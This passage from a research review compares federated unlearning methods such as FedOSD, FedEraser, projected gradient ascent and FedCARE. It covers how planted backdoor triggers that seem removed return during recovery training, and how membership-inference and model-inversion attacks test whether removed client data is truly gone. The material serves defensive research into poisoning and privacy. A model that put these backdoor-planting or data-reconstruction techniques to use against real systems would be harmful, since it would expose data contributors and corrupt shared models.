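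In the last row, the server looks for a step that improves the model for the remaining clients while it unlearns the target client, instead of leaving the remaining clients' losses unchanged. Accuracy rose, but a third of the backdoor attempts still succeeded, and on Fashion-MNIST 83.5 per cent did. Pan and colleagues explain that the model reaches a point where no step can improve every loss at once, long before it has forgotten the target client.

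### Reverting during recovery

The strongest evidence against earlier ascent methods comes from recovery training. The table shows the backdoor success rate on Fashion-MNIST before and after it.

| Method | 2 classes each | 5 classes each | IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRecovery | 63.7% → 96.0% | 69.3% → 87.3% | 49.8% → 80.6% |
| MoDe | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0.5% → 0.3% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| EWC-SGA | 0% → 93.5% | 0% → 40.0% | 10.1% → 37.8% |
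| Projected ascent | 0% → 85.7% | 0% → 74.5% | 10.1% → 19.9% |
| FedOSD | 0% → 2.3% | 0% → 2.1% | 0% → 0.4% |

A backdoor that seemed to be gone after projected ascent worked again in 85.7 per cent of cases after recovery. The remaining clients had never seen the trigger and could not have taught it to the model, so ascent must have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. The models also moved closer to their original parameters during recovery, as expected if they were reverting.

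This differs sharply from Halimi and colleagues' results on MNIST, where projected ascent left a backdoor success rate of about 10 per cent after one recovery round, no higher than retraining. In Pan and colleagues' IID test on the same dataset, the rate rose from 0.9 to 42.5 per cent, but they allowed about a hundred recovery rounds, which gave the backdoor more time to return. They also measured the distance limit from the original model instead of a reference model without the target client's last contribution, and they do not mention the rule that stops ascent after at most five passes over the data. Both results may therefore be correct for the versions tested.

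More local training made reverting worse under IID data. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor success rate after projected ascent and recovery rose from 19.9 per cent when each client went through its data once per round to 77.7 per cent when each did so five times.

FedOSD's protection during recovery is necessary to keep the backdoor from returning. In the five-class tests without it, the backdoor success rate rose from 0 to 24.4 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 34 per cent on CIFAR-10. The rate stayed at about 2 per cent on both datasets with the protection, and accuracy returned to the level of the original model.

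MoDe did not revert, but its models were less accurate. On Fashion-MNIST with two classes per client, its accuracy after recovery was 74.4 per cent, compared with 85.1 for FedOSD.

### A weak retraining baseline

Retraining ran for only 200 rounds in this study, compared with 2,000 for the original model. Under IID data, losing one client in ten should barely affect accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the retrained model reached 51.1 per cent, compared with 73.1 for the original and 68.3 for FedEraser, which is a shortened form of retraining.

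With five local passes per round, the retrained model on IID Fashion-MNIST improved from 84.0 to 89.6 per cent, almost matching the original model's 89.8, which confirms that retraining had stopped too early. With two classes per client, the retrained model did not improve, so some of the gap there may be a real effect of losing a client or may need many more rounds to close.

FedOSD's higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that it is better than retraining. FedOSD starts from a fully trained model, while the retrained model starts from scratch and stops early. Comparing FedOSD with the older ascent methods is fairer because they all start from the same model.

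The short baseline also affects the comparison of computation time. Over the 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, the clients' computation took 149 seconds with FedOSD and 145 seconds with retraining. FedOSD saves no time per round, because the remaining clients must compute gradients even while the target client is unlearning, so it is faster only if it needs fewer rounds than retraining. *FedCARE* reports 487 seconds for FedOSD and 7,892 seconds for retraining on the same dataset with a larger network.

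### Protecting inputs instead of gradients

*Subspace based Federated Unlearning* introduced a related idea, SFU, in 2023. A layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. If unlearning changes the weights by ΔW, the output changes by ΔW x. SFU chooses ΔW so that this output change is zero, or nearly zero, on the remaining clients' inputs.

To do this, each remaining client runs some of its data through the model and sends the server the inputs that reach each layer. The server combines these inputs and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they vary. It then removes those directions from the target client's ascent step. For example, if the inputs to a layer vary only along the first two dimensions, the server can change only the weights attached to the other dimensions.

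The remaining clients must therefore reveal something about their data. SFU multiplies the inputs by random factors before sending them, which leaves the main directions unchanged. The paper describes this as differential privacy, but multiplying an image by a single number only makes it brighter or darker. Pan and colleagues point out that an attacker could easily recover the original. They also object that the method protects only the records that clients select and doesn't work for layers with a bias term. The bias problem seems fixable, for instance by leaving the biases unchanged.

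The 2023 preprint reports that SFU beat other methods by 1 to 10 per cent on test sets from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When Pan and colleagues implemented it on Fashion-MNIST, they got very different results:

| | 2 classes each | 5 classes each | IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after unlearning | 34.5% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Backdoor after unlearning | 0% | 19.8% | 10.3% |
| Accuracy after recovery | 79.2% | 84.6% | 89.3% |
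| Backdoor after recovery | 54.7% | 56.3% | 38.6% |

SFU lost most of its accuracy during unlearning and then reverted. This is a failed replication of the method, but the setup differed from the original experiments. It used a different dataset, and each client contributed only one batch of records. The other settings were those of the main comparison, which allows up to 100 unlearning rounds, although SFU was designed to need only one.

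The abstract of the 2026 journal version of *Subspace based Federated Unlearning* calls the results "competitive" and "promising", whereas the preprint claimed to outperform other methods by a large margin. The abstract also describes the protected directions as those of the remaining clients' gradients, which makes SFU more similar to FedOSD.

### Artificial data in place of the remaining clients

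FedOSD needs the remaining clients in every unlearning round. *FedCARE* avoids this by giving the target client artificial data to stand in for theirs. The method has three stages:

1. The server trains a generator, a small network that produces artificial images of each class. It uses only the trained model, adjusting the generator until the model recognises its images as the intended class.
2. The target client computes a reference gradient on these images. If its ascent step would raise the loss on them, it removes the conflicting part.
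3. The remaining clients retrain only the model's last layer, and the server removes any part of their combined update that leads back towards the old last layer.

With one remaining client and an accurate generator, the correction is the same as FedOSD's before stretching. With several clients, a single reference gradient can hide conflicts with individual clients, just as the sum of their gradients does under secure aggregation. The paper reports average accuracy on the remaining data and accuracy by class, but these do not show whether individual clients lose accuracy.

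In the backdoor test on CIFAR-10, with ten clients and a Dirichlet parameter of α = 0.1, FedCARE reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0 and kept accuracy at 79.4 per cent, close to the 80 per cent of retraining. FedOSD also reached 0, with an accuracy of 79.3 per cent, which supports the method with evidence from a different group. MoDe left a backdoor success rate of 25.9 per cent, whereas the earlier study by Pan and colleagues had found no more than 6 per cent on CIFAR-10 after recovery.

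*FedCARE* also provides independent evidence of reverting. The backdoor success rate was 45.8 per cent when the remaining clients used ordinary averaging for recovery, and 20.7 per cent when only the last layer could change and the server's correction was left out. With the correction and all layers free to change, the rate was 29.6 per cent according to the paper's table and 36.6 per cent according to its text. Either figure suggests that part of the backdoor had survived in the earlier layers.

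Plain ascent did far less damage here than in the FedOSD experiments. Without the correction for conflict, accuracy on the remaining classes was 77.2 per cent, compared with 81.3 for the full method. These figures were measured after recovery, so they would not show any earlier collapse. Accuracy on the target client's classes fell further, to 67 per cent, compared with 78.6 for retraining, so ascent had removed knowledge that the remaining clients' data would have supplied.

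### Records that survive when the backdoor is gone

A backdoor is an unusual pattern that the experimenter adds, and a method may remove it without removing what the model learned from ordinary records. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* tests ordinary records directly. It trains models with and without the target client and gives each of that client's records a memorisation score, which measures how much more likely the model is to classify the record correctly if the client took part. A typical picture of a truck scores close to zero because the model can learn to recognise it from other clients' pictures of trucks. An odd picture scores high if the model can learn to recognise it only from that client's data.

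The next table shows accuracy on the target client's CIFAR-10 data after unlearning, for the 5 per cent of records with the highest scores and for all records. The uneven split uses α = 0.5.

| Method | Top 5%, IID | All records, IID | Top 5%, uneven | All records, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 12.8% | 90.3% | 12.2% | 80.4% |
| Projected ascent | 58.3% | 94.9% | 45.0% | 79.2% |
| FedRecovery | 73.9% | 95.6% | 43.6% | 76.9% |
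| FedOSD | 66.8% | 94.5% | 73.7% | 89.2% |
| FedMemPrune | 20.3% | 90.6% | 24.0% | 80.2% |

After projected ascent on the uneven split, nearly half of the most memorised records are still recognisable, even though the average is within about a point of retraining. FedOSD left almost three-quarters of them recognisable, although it eliminated the backdoor in two other studies. For a hospital asked to remove its patients' data, these records probably matter more than a backdoor.

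The paper's own method, FedMemPrune, is based on the idea that parameters with little effect on the remaining clients are the most likely to hold such memories. It resets a fixed share of them (40 per cent in one test) to random values, and the remaining clients then train the model again. This takes about half as long as retraining from scratch.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gaps somewhat. The top groups contain records that retrained models tend to get wrong, so the retrained models used to score the records will do badly on them. For the next 5 per cent of records in the uneven test, the paper reports that retrained models averaged 20.66 per cent, with a standard deviation of 14.61. Three models at 0, 31 and 31 per cent would give these figures, which suggests that the records were scored mainly with the model at 0 per cent. The other two would then be a fairer standard, but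 FedOSD still reached 61.5 per cent on these records, about twice their result.

### When ordinary training is enough

The same study tests whether the remaining clients can remove the target client's influence just by continuing to train without it. The results depend strongly on how much the clients' data overlaps. A lower α means more uneven data.

| Split of CIFAR-10 | Top 5% after further training | Top 5% after retraining | Test accuracy after retraining |
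|---|---|---|---|
| One class per client (α → 0) | 0% | 0% | 13.9% |
| α = 0.1 | 92.8% | 48.4% | 51.3% |
| α = 1 | 100% | 15.1% | 77.5% |
| α = 10 | 100% | 7.0% | 78.6% |

Further training matched retraining only in the most extreme split, where no other client has the target client's class. The network soon stops predicting a class that is missing from its training data. Test accuracy in that split was only 16.3 per cent after further training and 13.9 per cent after retraining, so neither model was of much use. At α = 0.1, which many papers treat as highly uneven, the model still recognised most of the memorised records.

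Romandini and colleagues found that a departed client's influence faded much faster when client data was very uneven, but they removed one client out of 500 and measured accuracy on all of its data. The memorisation study removed one client out of ten, which presumably had much more influence on the model.

### Choosing who helps with recovery

If the remaining clients' data overlaps with the target client's, it may matter which of them help retrain the model. Nguyen and Pham tested this with 64 clients, removing the one with false labels. Their selection rule, which favours clients unlike the target client, picked 25 of the other 63 for retraining.

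They compared this with choosing the clients most similar to the target client. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, their choice gave 54.5 per cent accuracy on the remaining clients' data and 0 per cent on the falsely labelled data, while the similar clients gave 37.7 and 7.7 per cent. At α = 1 the choice hardly mattered: accuracy on the remaining data was 82.8 per cent with their choice and 81.7 per cent with the similar clients. Client selection is therefore mainly useful when data is very uneven, which is also when leaving out a client is most likely to leave out a rare class.

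This approach is in tension with the memorisation study, which argues that knowledge shared with the remaining clients should stay in the model. Nguyen and Pham avoid similar clients because training with them may restore knowledge related to the target client. But retraining uses all the remaining clients, including the similar ones, and scored 6.9 per cent on the falsely labelled data. If retraining is the standard, 7.7 per cent is closer to the correct result than 0. A lower score is welcome when the labels are false, but for an honest client it could mean that the model has forgotten too much.

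### Conflicting results for FedEraser

Three of these studies tested FedEraser on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, and they disagree widely about how well it works:

| Study | Clients | Split | Retained accuracy, retraining | Retained accuracy, FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 10 | 2 classes each | 50.7% | 45.4% |
| *FedCARE* | 10 | α = 0.1 | 81.6% | 81.0% |
| Nguyen and Pham | 64 | α = 0.1 | 55.3% | 9.7% |

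The last two studies both used ResNet-18 and the same α, but FedEraser almost matched retraining in one and did no better than guessing in the other. Uneven data alone cannot explain this difference, because Nguyen and Pham found that FedEraser also did poorly at α = 1, reaching 24.7 per cent compared with 86.9 for retraining.

The number of rounds is a more likely reason. Nguyen and Pham allowed 20 rounds for unlearning, and FedEraser has to rebuild the model from its untrained state. This would fit the earlier CIFAR-100 test, in which FedEraser matched retraining only after 30 more rounds of ordinary training.

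## Independent comparisons and realistic deployments

Researchers who mainly compare existing methods have less reason to favour one than those who propose a method and choose its settings and the methods it is compared with. Their studies broadly confirm that FedEraser and projected ascent can remove planted backdoors, but their findings differ from the inventors' on how fast FedEraser is and how well a model recovers from ascent.

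### Two early comparisons

*An Empirical Study of Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2023) trained a small network on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using five clients with IID data. The target client put a small square on 90 per cent of its images and gave them a false label. In the main test, this client left after 50 rounds on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Unlearning took 5 rounds on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, followed by 15 and 30 rounds of recovery training, respectively.

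| Dataset and method | Accuracy after unlearning | Backdoor | Accuracy after recovery | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, retraining | 99.1% | 10.2% | 99.1% | 10.1% |
| MNIST, FedEraser | 92.4% | 10.2% | 98.8% | 10.1% |
| MNIST, projected ascent | 39.5% | 0% | 99.0% | 11.6% |
| MNIST, continued training | 99.3% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, retraining | 79.6% | 9.5% | 79.6% | 10.1% |
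| CIFAR-10, FedEraser | 40.1% | 5.9% | 80.3% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10, projected ascent | 56.7% | 0% | 80.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, continued training | 79.9% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 48.8% |

A backdoor rate of about 10 per cent probably means that the trigger has no effect, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the trigger's class. Before recovery, FedEraser performs far better than gradient ascent on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10. After recovery, the two methods perform almost equally.

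FedEraser's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost 40 points below retraining before recovery, whereas the original FedEraser paper reported a gap of half a point. The likely reason is again that FedEraser had too few rounds.

On CIFAR-10, projected ascent was 33 times faster than retraining and FedEraser was 7.3 times faster, but these figures leave out recovery. Retraining took about 109 seconds per round, so 30 recovery rounds would add roughly 3,270 seconds to either method. This would reduce the speed-up to about 3 times for projected ascent and 2.3 times for FedEraser.

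The ranking also changed when the target client left early. After 20 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, FedEraser was only 1.1 times faster than retraining. Projected ascent was still 13 times faster than retraining, but the backdoor success rate rose back to almost 100 per cent during recovery. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend retraining for early departures, when there is little training to repeat.

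In a final phase, the target client rejoined. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate at the start of this phase was 67 per cent for the model from projected ascent and zero for FedEraser and retraining. The study counts a quick return as an advantage, but it could also mean that the model had kept traces of the trigger. On MNIST, however, the retrained model learned the trigger faster, which doesn't fit that explanation.

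Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Federated Unlearning*, compared the same two methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They do not state the number of clients or how they divided the data. On CIFAR-10, FedEraser and projected ascent both reduced the backdoor success rate from 97 to about 10 per cent, the same as retraining, with test accuracy of about 81 per cent. Continuing to train without the target client left the rate at 96 per cent.

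A less common measure, erroneous memory, did separate the two methods. It is based on images from the target client that the model misclassifies. On CIFAR-10 the score was 0.02 for the original model, 13.3 for retraining, 11.0 for FedEraser and 0.4 for projected ascent. The pattern was the same on SVHN, but the two methods had similar scores on MNIST. This fits the earlier finding that ascent can remove a backdoor without removing what the model memorized from ordinary data.

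Zhao and colleagues also rank the methods by how far their parameters are from the retrained model's. FedEraser came closest on CIFAR-10, at 135.8, but the original model was already at 140.3. On MNIST, projected ascent ended more than a hundred times as far from the retrained model as the original model was, yet it still matched retraining on accuracy and the backdoor test. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* concludes from its own experiments that parameter distance is not an effective measure of unlearning.

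### A benchmark with hospital data

All these experiments divide one public dataset among simulated clients. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) calls the alternative a natural split, in which each client keeps the data of one real user, device or hospital. A natural split preserves differences between scanners or handwriting, whereas an artificial split mostly changes how many examples of each class a client holds.

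In *Lethe*, Chen and Shu (2026) tested twelve unlearning methods on medical images. Some datasets have natural splits, including Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from five hospitals. They divided others artificially among 20 clients with α = 0.1. Every method had five passes of unlearning and five rounds of recovery. The table shows accuracy on Camelyon17 and on BloodMNIST, an artificially divided set of blood-cell images.

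| Method | BloodMNIST, remaining clients | Camelyon17, remaining hospitals | Camelyon17, departed hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 60.4% | 68.7% | 78.4% |
| FedEraser | 65.1% | 71.1% | 68.5% |
| FedRecovery | 61.5% | 69.2% | 74.4% |
| Projected ascent | 17.7% | 56.3% | 51.2% |
| Plain ascent | 7.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% |

FedEraser kept the model accurate on both kinds of split, but on four datasets it ran at only 0.6 to 1.1 times the speed of retraining, compared with about four times in its original evaluation. Half-length calibration should in theory halve the time, even if the server stores every round. Handling the stored updates may account for some of the difference. FedEraser was also more accurate than retraining on five of the six classification datasets, so the retrained models may have needed more rounds.

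Both forms of ascent badly damaged the classifiers. On BloodMNIST, projected ascent left accuracy at about 18 to 23 per cent whether α was 0.1, 0.5 or 1, which supports the earlier evidence that uneven data is not the main cause. Five rounds of recovery did not repair the model, although accuracy in Nguyen and colleagues' MNIST test had already returned to 97 per cent when recovery began.

The distance limit may explain much of this. Chen and Shu let projected ascent move the model up to 10 units from its reference model, but the original and retrained classifiers were only 0.35 units apart on average. Halimi and colleagues calculated the limit separately for each model. A tighter limit might have given projected ascent a much better result, so the benchmark is stronger evidence against plain ascent than against the projected version.

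Plain ascent looked harmless on tasks other than classification. When the model outlined polyps in endoscopy images, its score for overlap with the correct outline was 0.648 after ascent and 0.647 after retraining. But ascent had hardly changed the model, and a membership attack still worked much better against it than against FedEraser's model. When the task was to translate one type of brain scan into another, with data from three London hospitals, both forms of ascent again came close to retraining.

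The accuracy tests had little to detect in these cases. On the departed client's polyp images, the original model scored 0.570 and the retrained model 0.557, so a method that did nothing would have passed. Camelyon17 has the same problem, since the retrained model was more accurate on the departed hospital's slides than on the slides it was trained on. Chen and Shu conclude that how much the methods' results differ depends more on the difficulty of the request than on which methods are chosen. They recommend testing harder cases, such as removing the only client with a certain class.

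In *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank*, the target client adds noise to its updates so that unlearning has a visible effect.

### Do artificial splits hide unfair losses?

*Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial data splits make unlearning look safer for the remaining clients than it is. The researchers gave clients images from different public datasets. In one experiment, five clients held small CIFAR-10 pictures and five held larger ImageNet photographs of the same nine classes. One client then asked the federation to forget its images of one class.

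They tested three general approaches: local retraining without those images, training with false labels, and zeroing the neurons most active for the class. Zeroing reduced the first client's accuracy on the class from 94.3 to 7.9 per cent. It also reduced the other nine clients' accuracy on that class to between 6 and 18 per cent, although none of them had requested unlearning. Average accuracy over all classes fell from 90.9 to 73.7 per cent.

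That is a serious loss for the remaining clients, but the experiment doesn't show that artificial splits would have hidden it, because Huang and colleagues did not run the same methods on one. They also did not test FedEraser or gradient ascent, and a split made from several public datasets is still not a natural one.

Some of the other conclusions are doubtful. In a similar test with handwritten digits, the first client's accuracy on the forgotten digit was still 97.9 per cent after retraining. The study treats this as failed forgetting, although the other clients still had examples of that digit. In the nine-class experiment, retraining lowered the ninth client's accuracy on the forgotten class from 100 to 73.9 per cent. These percentages fit a test set of only 23 images, in which case the drop is six images.

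*FedShard* (2025) tests FedEraser for unfairness. In its simulation, clients leave if unlearning for another client makes the model too much worse for them. More clients left after FedEraser than after methods based on retraining. The number grew as the clients' data became more similar, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Pan and colleagues' results. The paper proposes a competing method, but its test raises the possibility that one deletion could lead to several more.

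### Why rankings change between studies

Changing the size or type of model can reverse a result. BFU, a method based on Bayesian statistics, left accuracy at 6 per cent on abdominal scans when Chen and Shu used a small network and at 78 per cent when they used ResNet-18. By contrast, FedQUIT, in which the target client trains the model to imitate its old outputs with the right answer suppressed, matched retraining on the small network but fell 14 points behind it on ResNet-18. A ranking based on one network may therefore be of little use to a hospital that uses a different one.

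The number of clients matters partly because each client in a larger federation usually has less data. *FedCARE* reported results within a point of retraining at α = 0.1 with ten clients. In the medical benchmark, with 20 clients and the same α, FedCARE was 4 to 34 points less accurate than retraining on four datasets. At α = 1, it was within about a point of retraining on all four. Chen and Shu also found that FedCARE became unstable when each client had fewer records. Its success may therefore depend on how much data the clients hold as well as how uneven that data is.

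Some papers that propose new methods now vary the number of clients. *FUPareto* (2026), for example, compares its method with FedEraser and projected ascent in federations of 10, 20 and 50 clients, and when several clients leave at once.

Comparisons of resource use depend on what researchers count. Nguyen and Pham add the resources used in the original training to those used in unlearning, because some methods require extra work before anyone asks to leave. This total is fairer for an operator who has yet to choose a method. Once a federation has finished training, only the resources still needed matter, and these should include those used for recovery.

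Few studies have tested repeated unlearning requests. Chen and Shu removed three clients one after another and found that the damage did not build up, but they tested only FedQUIT and PUF, which applies the target client's update in reverse, and not FedEraser or projected ascent. Testing this matters for FedEraser because each rebuild reuses update lengths from the one before.

The benchmark also assumes that the remaining clients are available for recovery. If the server must wait for every client, one slow hospital can delay the whole federation. *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (2026) proposes a protocol that lets erasure proceed without blocking the other clients. This would reduce delays caused by slow hospitals, but it would not necessarily help recovery when a hospital is unavailable.

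### Federated language models

In *Oblivionis*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested gradient ascent on Llama language models with 30 clients, three of which took part in each round. The clients trained only small adapters on questions about invented authors. In each round, one randomly chosen client asked the federation to forget some of its records, so the tests cover forgetting records, not whole clients.

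With ordinary federated averaging, ascent did moderate damage. A combined score for the knowledge the model should keep fell from 0.50 to 0.46 in a one-billion-parameter model and from 0.59 to 0.52 in a three-billion-parameter one. Retrained models scored 0.51 and 0.59. The damage was much milder than the collapse that plain ascent caused in the non-federated tests, perhaps because the server averaged each ascent step with ordinary updates from other clients.

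The result was very different with FedAvgM, a form of averaging in which the server adds momentum by carrying part of each round's movement into the next. The score after ascent was practically zero for both models, while retraining still reached 0.47 and 0.56. Momentum may have kept pushing the model in the ascent direction after the client had finished. The three other unlearning methods in the comparison also collapsed, so the problem was not specific to ascent.

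A model that collapses like this, losing nearly all its useful knowledge, can still score better on forgetting than a retrained one. The three-billion-parameter model scored 0.79 after ascent with momentum, compared with 0.64 for retraining, on a scale where higher is supposed to be better.

Other language-model studies use different baselines. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compares its method with gradient difference, which combines ascent with ordinary training. *FIRM* (2026) covers models with up to eight billion parameters but leaves open how to handle clients that drop out. *Oblivionis* also omits FedEraser from its baselines, so these studies do not show whether calibrated replay works on language models.

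### Systems in real use

Federated learning is in practical use. Ng and colleagues mention next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, a model that predicts how much oxygen COVID-19 patients will need, and models of loan default. However, the comparisons described above all use simulated deletion requests, and none includes a hospital group, bank or keyboard provider that used FedEraser or gradient ascent to remove a real client.

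It is unclear how often unlearning requests would arrive, how long operators would keep clients' updates, and how many remaining clients would still have their data and agree to help. A medical consortium might also have to revalidate its model after every deletion, which could take longer than the unlearning.

Gradient ascent also requires the departing client to run the unlearning. A bank that leaves a consortium after a dispute may not want to run several more passes over its data for its former partners.

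## Attacks as tests of whether data has gone

Each attack used to test unlearning detects one kind of trace. A backdoor test checks for a planted trigger, and a simple membership test checks for records on which the model is unusually confident. If the attack fails, the data may have gone, or it may have left a different kind of trace. A proven bound on the difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one does not have this weakness.

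### Planted patterns and ordinary records

Backdoor tests are good at detecting failed unlearning, because a trigger that still works can only have come from the target client. A trigger that stops working is much weaker evidence that unlearning succeeded. Many of the target client's images share the same trigger, and a small change to the model may disable it while the model still recognises ordinary records, as happened with FedOSD under uneven data. A trigger that seems to have gone may also return during recovery training.

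Other planted patterns have the same weakness. Nan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FedUP*, removed a client whose data had deliberately false labels. All the methods in the table came within five percentage points of retraining in how often the model still gave the false labels. Their membership inference scores differed much more:

| Dataset and model | Retraining | Projected ascent | FedEraser | FedUP |
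|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| News articles, TinyBERT | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

On CIFAR-100, the false labels had almost disappeared in every case, but the membership score ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. The table gives no margins of error, so small differences may be noise. The scores for retraining also vary widely, so a score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the retrained model's.

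### What an average membership score hides

In *Federated Unlearning*, the FedEraser paper, the attack trained on the original model's outputs had an average precision of about 0.50 and an average recall of 0.726 against the rebuilt models. If half of the test records were members, a precision of 0.50 is no better than guessing. The high recall would then mean only that the attacker called most records members, whether they were or not.

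An attack can expose a few people even when its average accuracy is this close to guessing. Suppose a hospital removes 1,000 patient records, and an attacker can identify 20 of them with certainty but has to guess about the other 980. The attacker will be right on about 510 records, or 51 per cent, so the deletion will look successful.

A more revealing measure is the share of members that the attacker identifies while wrongly labelling only 1 per cent of non-members as members. *EASE* (Ding, Wu and Huang, 2026) includes this measure in its tests of federated unlearning. In the hospital example, the attacker would find the 20 exposed records and about 10 others by chance. Together these are about 3 per cent of the members, three times as many as guessing would find.

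FedEraser's attack also applies one rule to every record. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 95 per cent to the correct diagnosis for an ordinary X-ray, whether or not it trained on that X-ray. For an unusual X-ray, the probability is 40 per cent with training and 5 per cent without. A rule based on high confidence will pick out the ordinary X-ray, although the model's confidence on the unusual one is much better evidence of whether that X-ray was in the training data.

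In the FedEraser experiments on CIFAR-10, the membership attack did slightly worse against the rebuilt model than against the retrained one, but the loss on the target client's data was less favourable. The rebuilt model's average loss was 0.020, closer to the original model's 0.012 than to the retrained model's 0.035. Its accuracy on the same data was slightly lower than the retrained model's, so the evidence is mixed, which the membership score alone would not have shown.

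### Attacks on individual records

The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, tests each record separately. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group's confidence on that record is closer to that of the model under attack. U-LiRA adapts this to unlearning by including shadow models that have learned the record and then unlearned it. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes U-LiRA as the strongest per-record attack for testing unlearning so far.

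In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), the U-LiRA attack did much better than a simpler one against every unlearning algorithm tested. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) used U-LiRA on CIFAR-10 models that had unlearned a whole class. The attack distinguished these models from retrained ones with 68 to 98 per cent accuracy, depending on the unlearning method. Perfect unlearning would give 50 per cent. The test used only three shadow models of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain, but even the lowest was well above 50 per cent.

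*Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It reports that its method, LOFT, reduced LiRA and another strong attack to almost the level of guessing. However, the LiRA shadow models were ordinary models trained with or without the removed data. None had gone through LOFT, so the attacker could not learn what traces LOFT leaves. The result is also an average over all records.

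*Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) defends simpler attacks on the grounds that they usually rank unlearning methods in the same order as U-LiRA. That makes them useful for checking whether a change improves a method, but a correct ranking does not show that the best method is good enough.

Unlearning can also expose people who did not ask for their data to be removed. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that an attacker who can query the model before and after unlearning learns more about whose data remains in the training set. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) found that approximate unlearning can weaken the privacy of retained records in models trained without differential privacy.

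These studies of individual records used models trained on pooled data. Approximate federated methods have no obvious protection against the same attacks, but they could leak more or less information.

### Why very low accuracy is a bad sign

*Federated Unlearning* treats lower accuracy on the target client's data as better unlearning. By that standard, the ideal model would misclassify all the client's records, but a model retrained without them often classifies them well. In the FedEraser experiments, retrained models correctly classified 95 per cent of the target client's shopping records and 57.7 per cent of its CIFAR-10 photographs, roughly the same as for test data.

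Suppose a model recognises almost every truck but confidently misclassifies one client's trucks. An attacker with those pictures could infer that somebody had asked for their removal. A membership test that looks only for high confidence in the correct label would miss this and give the model an excellent score. U-LiRA can detect it because its unlearned shadow models show how a model responds to removed records.

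Ding and colleagues tested this with a federated model that matches photographs to captions. After gradient ascent, the model ranked the right match first for only 1.8 per cent of the target client's pairs, but its membership score was 54.5, compared with 16.7 after retraining. FedEraser's model still ranked the right match first for 69.8 per cent of the pairs, yet had a lower membership score, 48.9. Ascent also ruined the model for the remaining clients. It ranked the right match first for 1.6 per cent of their pairs, compared with 90.7 per cent after retraining.

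These figures need some caution. An attack on a retrained model should normally be around 50 per cent accurate, so the membership score probably measures something else, such as the share of removed records that the attacker labels as members. The retrained model also correctly matched only 0.1 per cent of the removed pairs, which is surprisingly low for a model built on a pretrained image-text system, because such systems can usually match many captions they have never seen.

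A fair test would therefore count a score below the retrained model's as an error, just like a score above it. Because training is random, it would also need several retrained models to show how much their scores vary.

### Reconstructing the removed data

Three studies from 2025 tried to recover the removed data itself: *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (Zhou and Zhu), *DRAUN* (Lamri, Alam and colleagues) and *Verifiably Forgotten?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues). All three assume an attacker who follows the protocol but analyses all the information they handle.

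| Study | What the attacker sees | Unlearning methods | Recovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Zhu | Each client's updates during training and unlearning | Retraining, FedEraser and others | Fairly clear when the client had one image, blurred and incomplete when it had eight |
| Lamri and colleagues | The target client's unlearning update | Plain and projected ascent, and three others | Close copies of single images, noisier for groups of colour photographs |
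| Zhang and colleagues | A proof of unlearning with an entry for each removed record | Retraining and projected ascent | Recognisable shapes, colours and textures for 1,000 images |

The results for gradient ascent are the least surprising, because an ascent update is an ordinary gradient with its sign reversed and so contains the same information about the data. Lamri and colleagues measured how similar the recovered images were to the originals on a scale where 1 means identical. For single CIFAR-10 images, the average was 0.84 after projected ascent and 0.85 after plain ascent. For two methods that combine ascent with training on the client's other data, the averages were 0.61 and 0.64.

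The attack doesn't require the server to know which unlearning method the client used, although the study assumes the server knows the labels of the removed images. Secure aggregation could hide the client's update among those of other clients, but not in projected ascent, where the target client works alone during unlearning.

Zhou and Zhu's results depend strongly on how much data each client has. When they removed one image from a client that had 256, they could still recover it fairly clearly after approximate unlearning. After retraining, they got a clear image for only one of the four clients shown. Their attack on a whole client weights that client's updates from the original training nine times as heavily as the difference between the old and new models. Much of what it recovers therefore comes from the update history, and keeping that history is dangerous even if nobody asks for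 deletion.

When a whole class was removed, Zhou and Zhu could identify it from changes in the model's last layer, without reconstructing images. The method always succeeded when one to three classes were removed, and it identified all four in 80 per cent of trials when four were removed.

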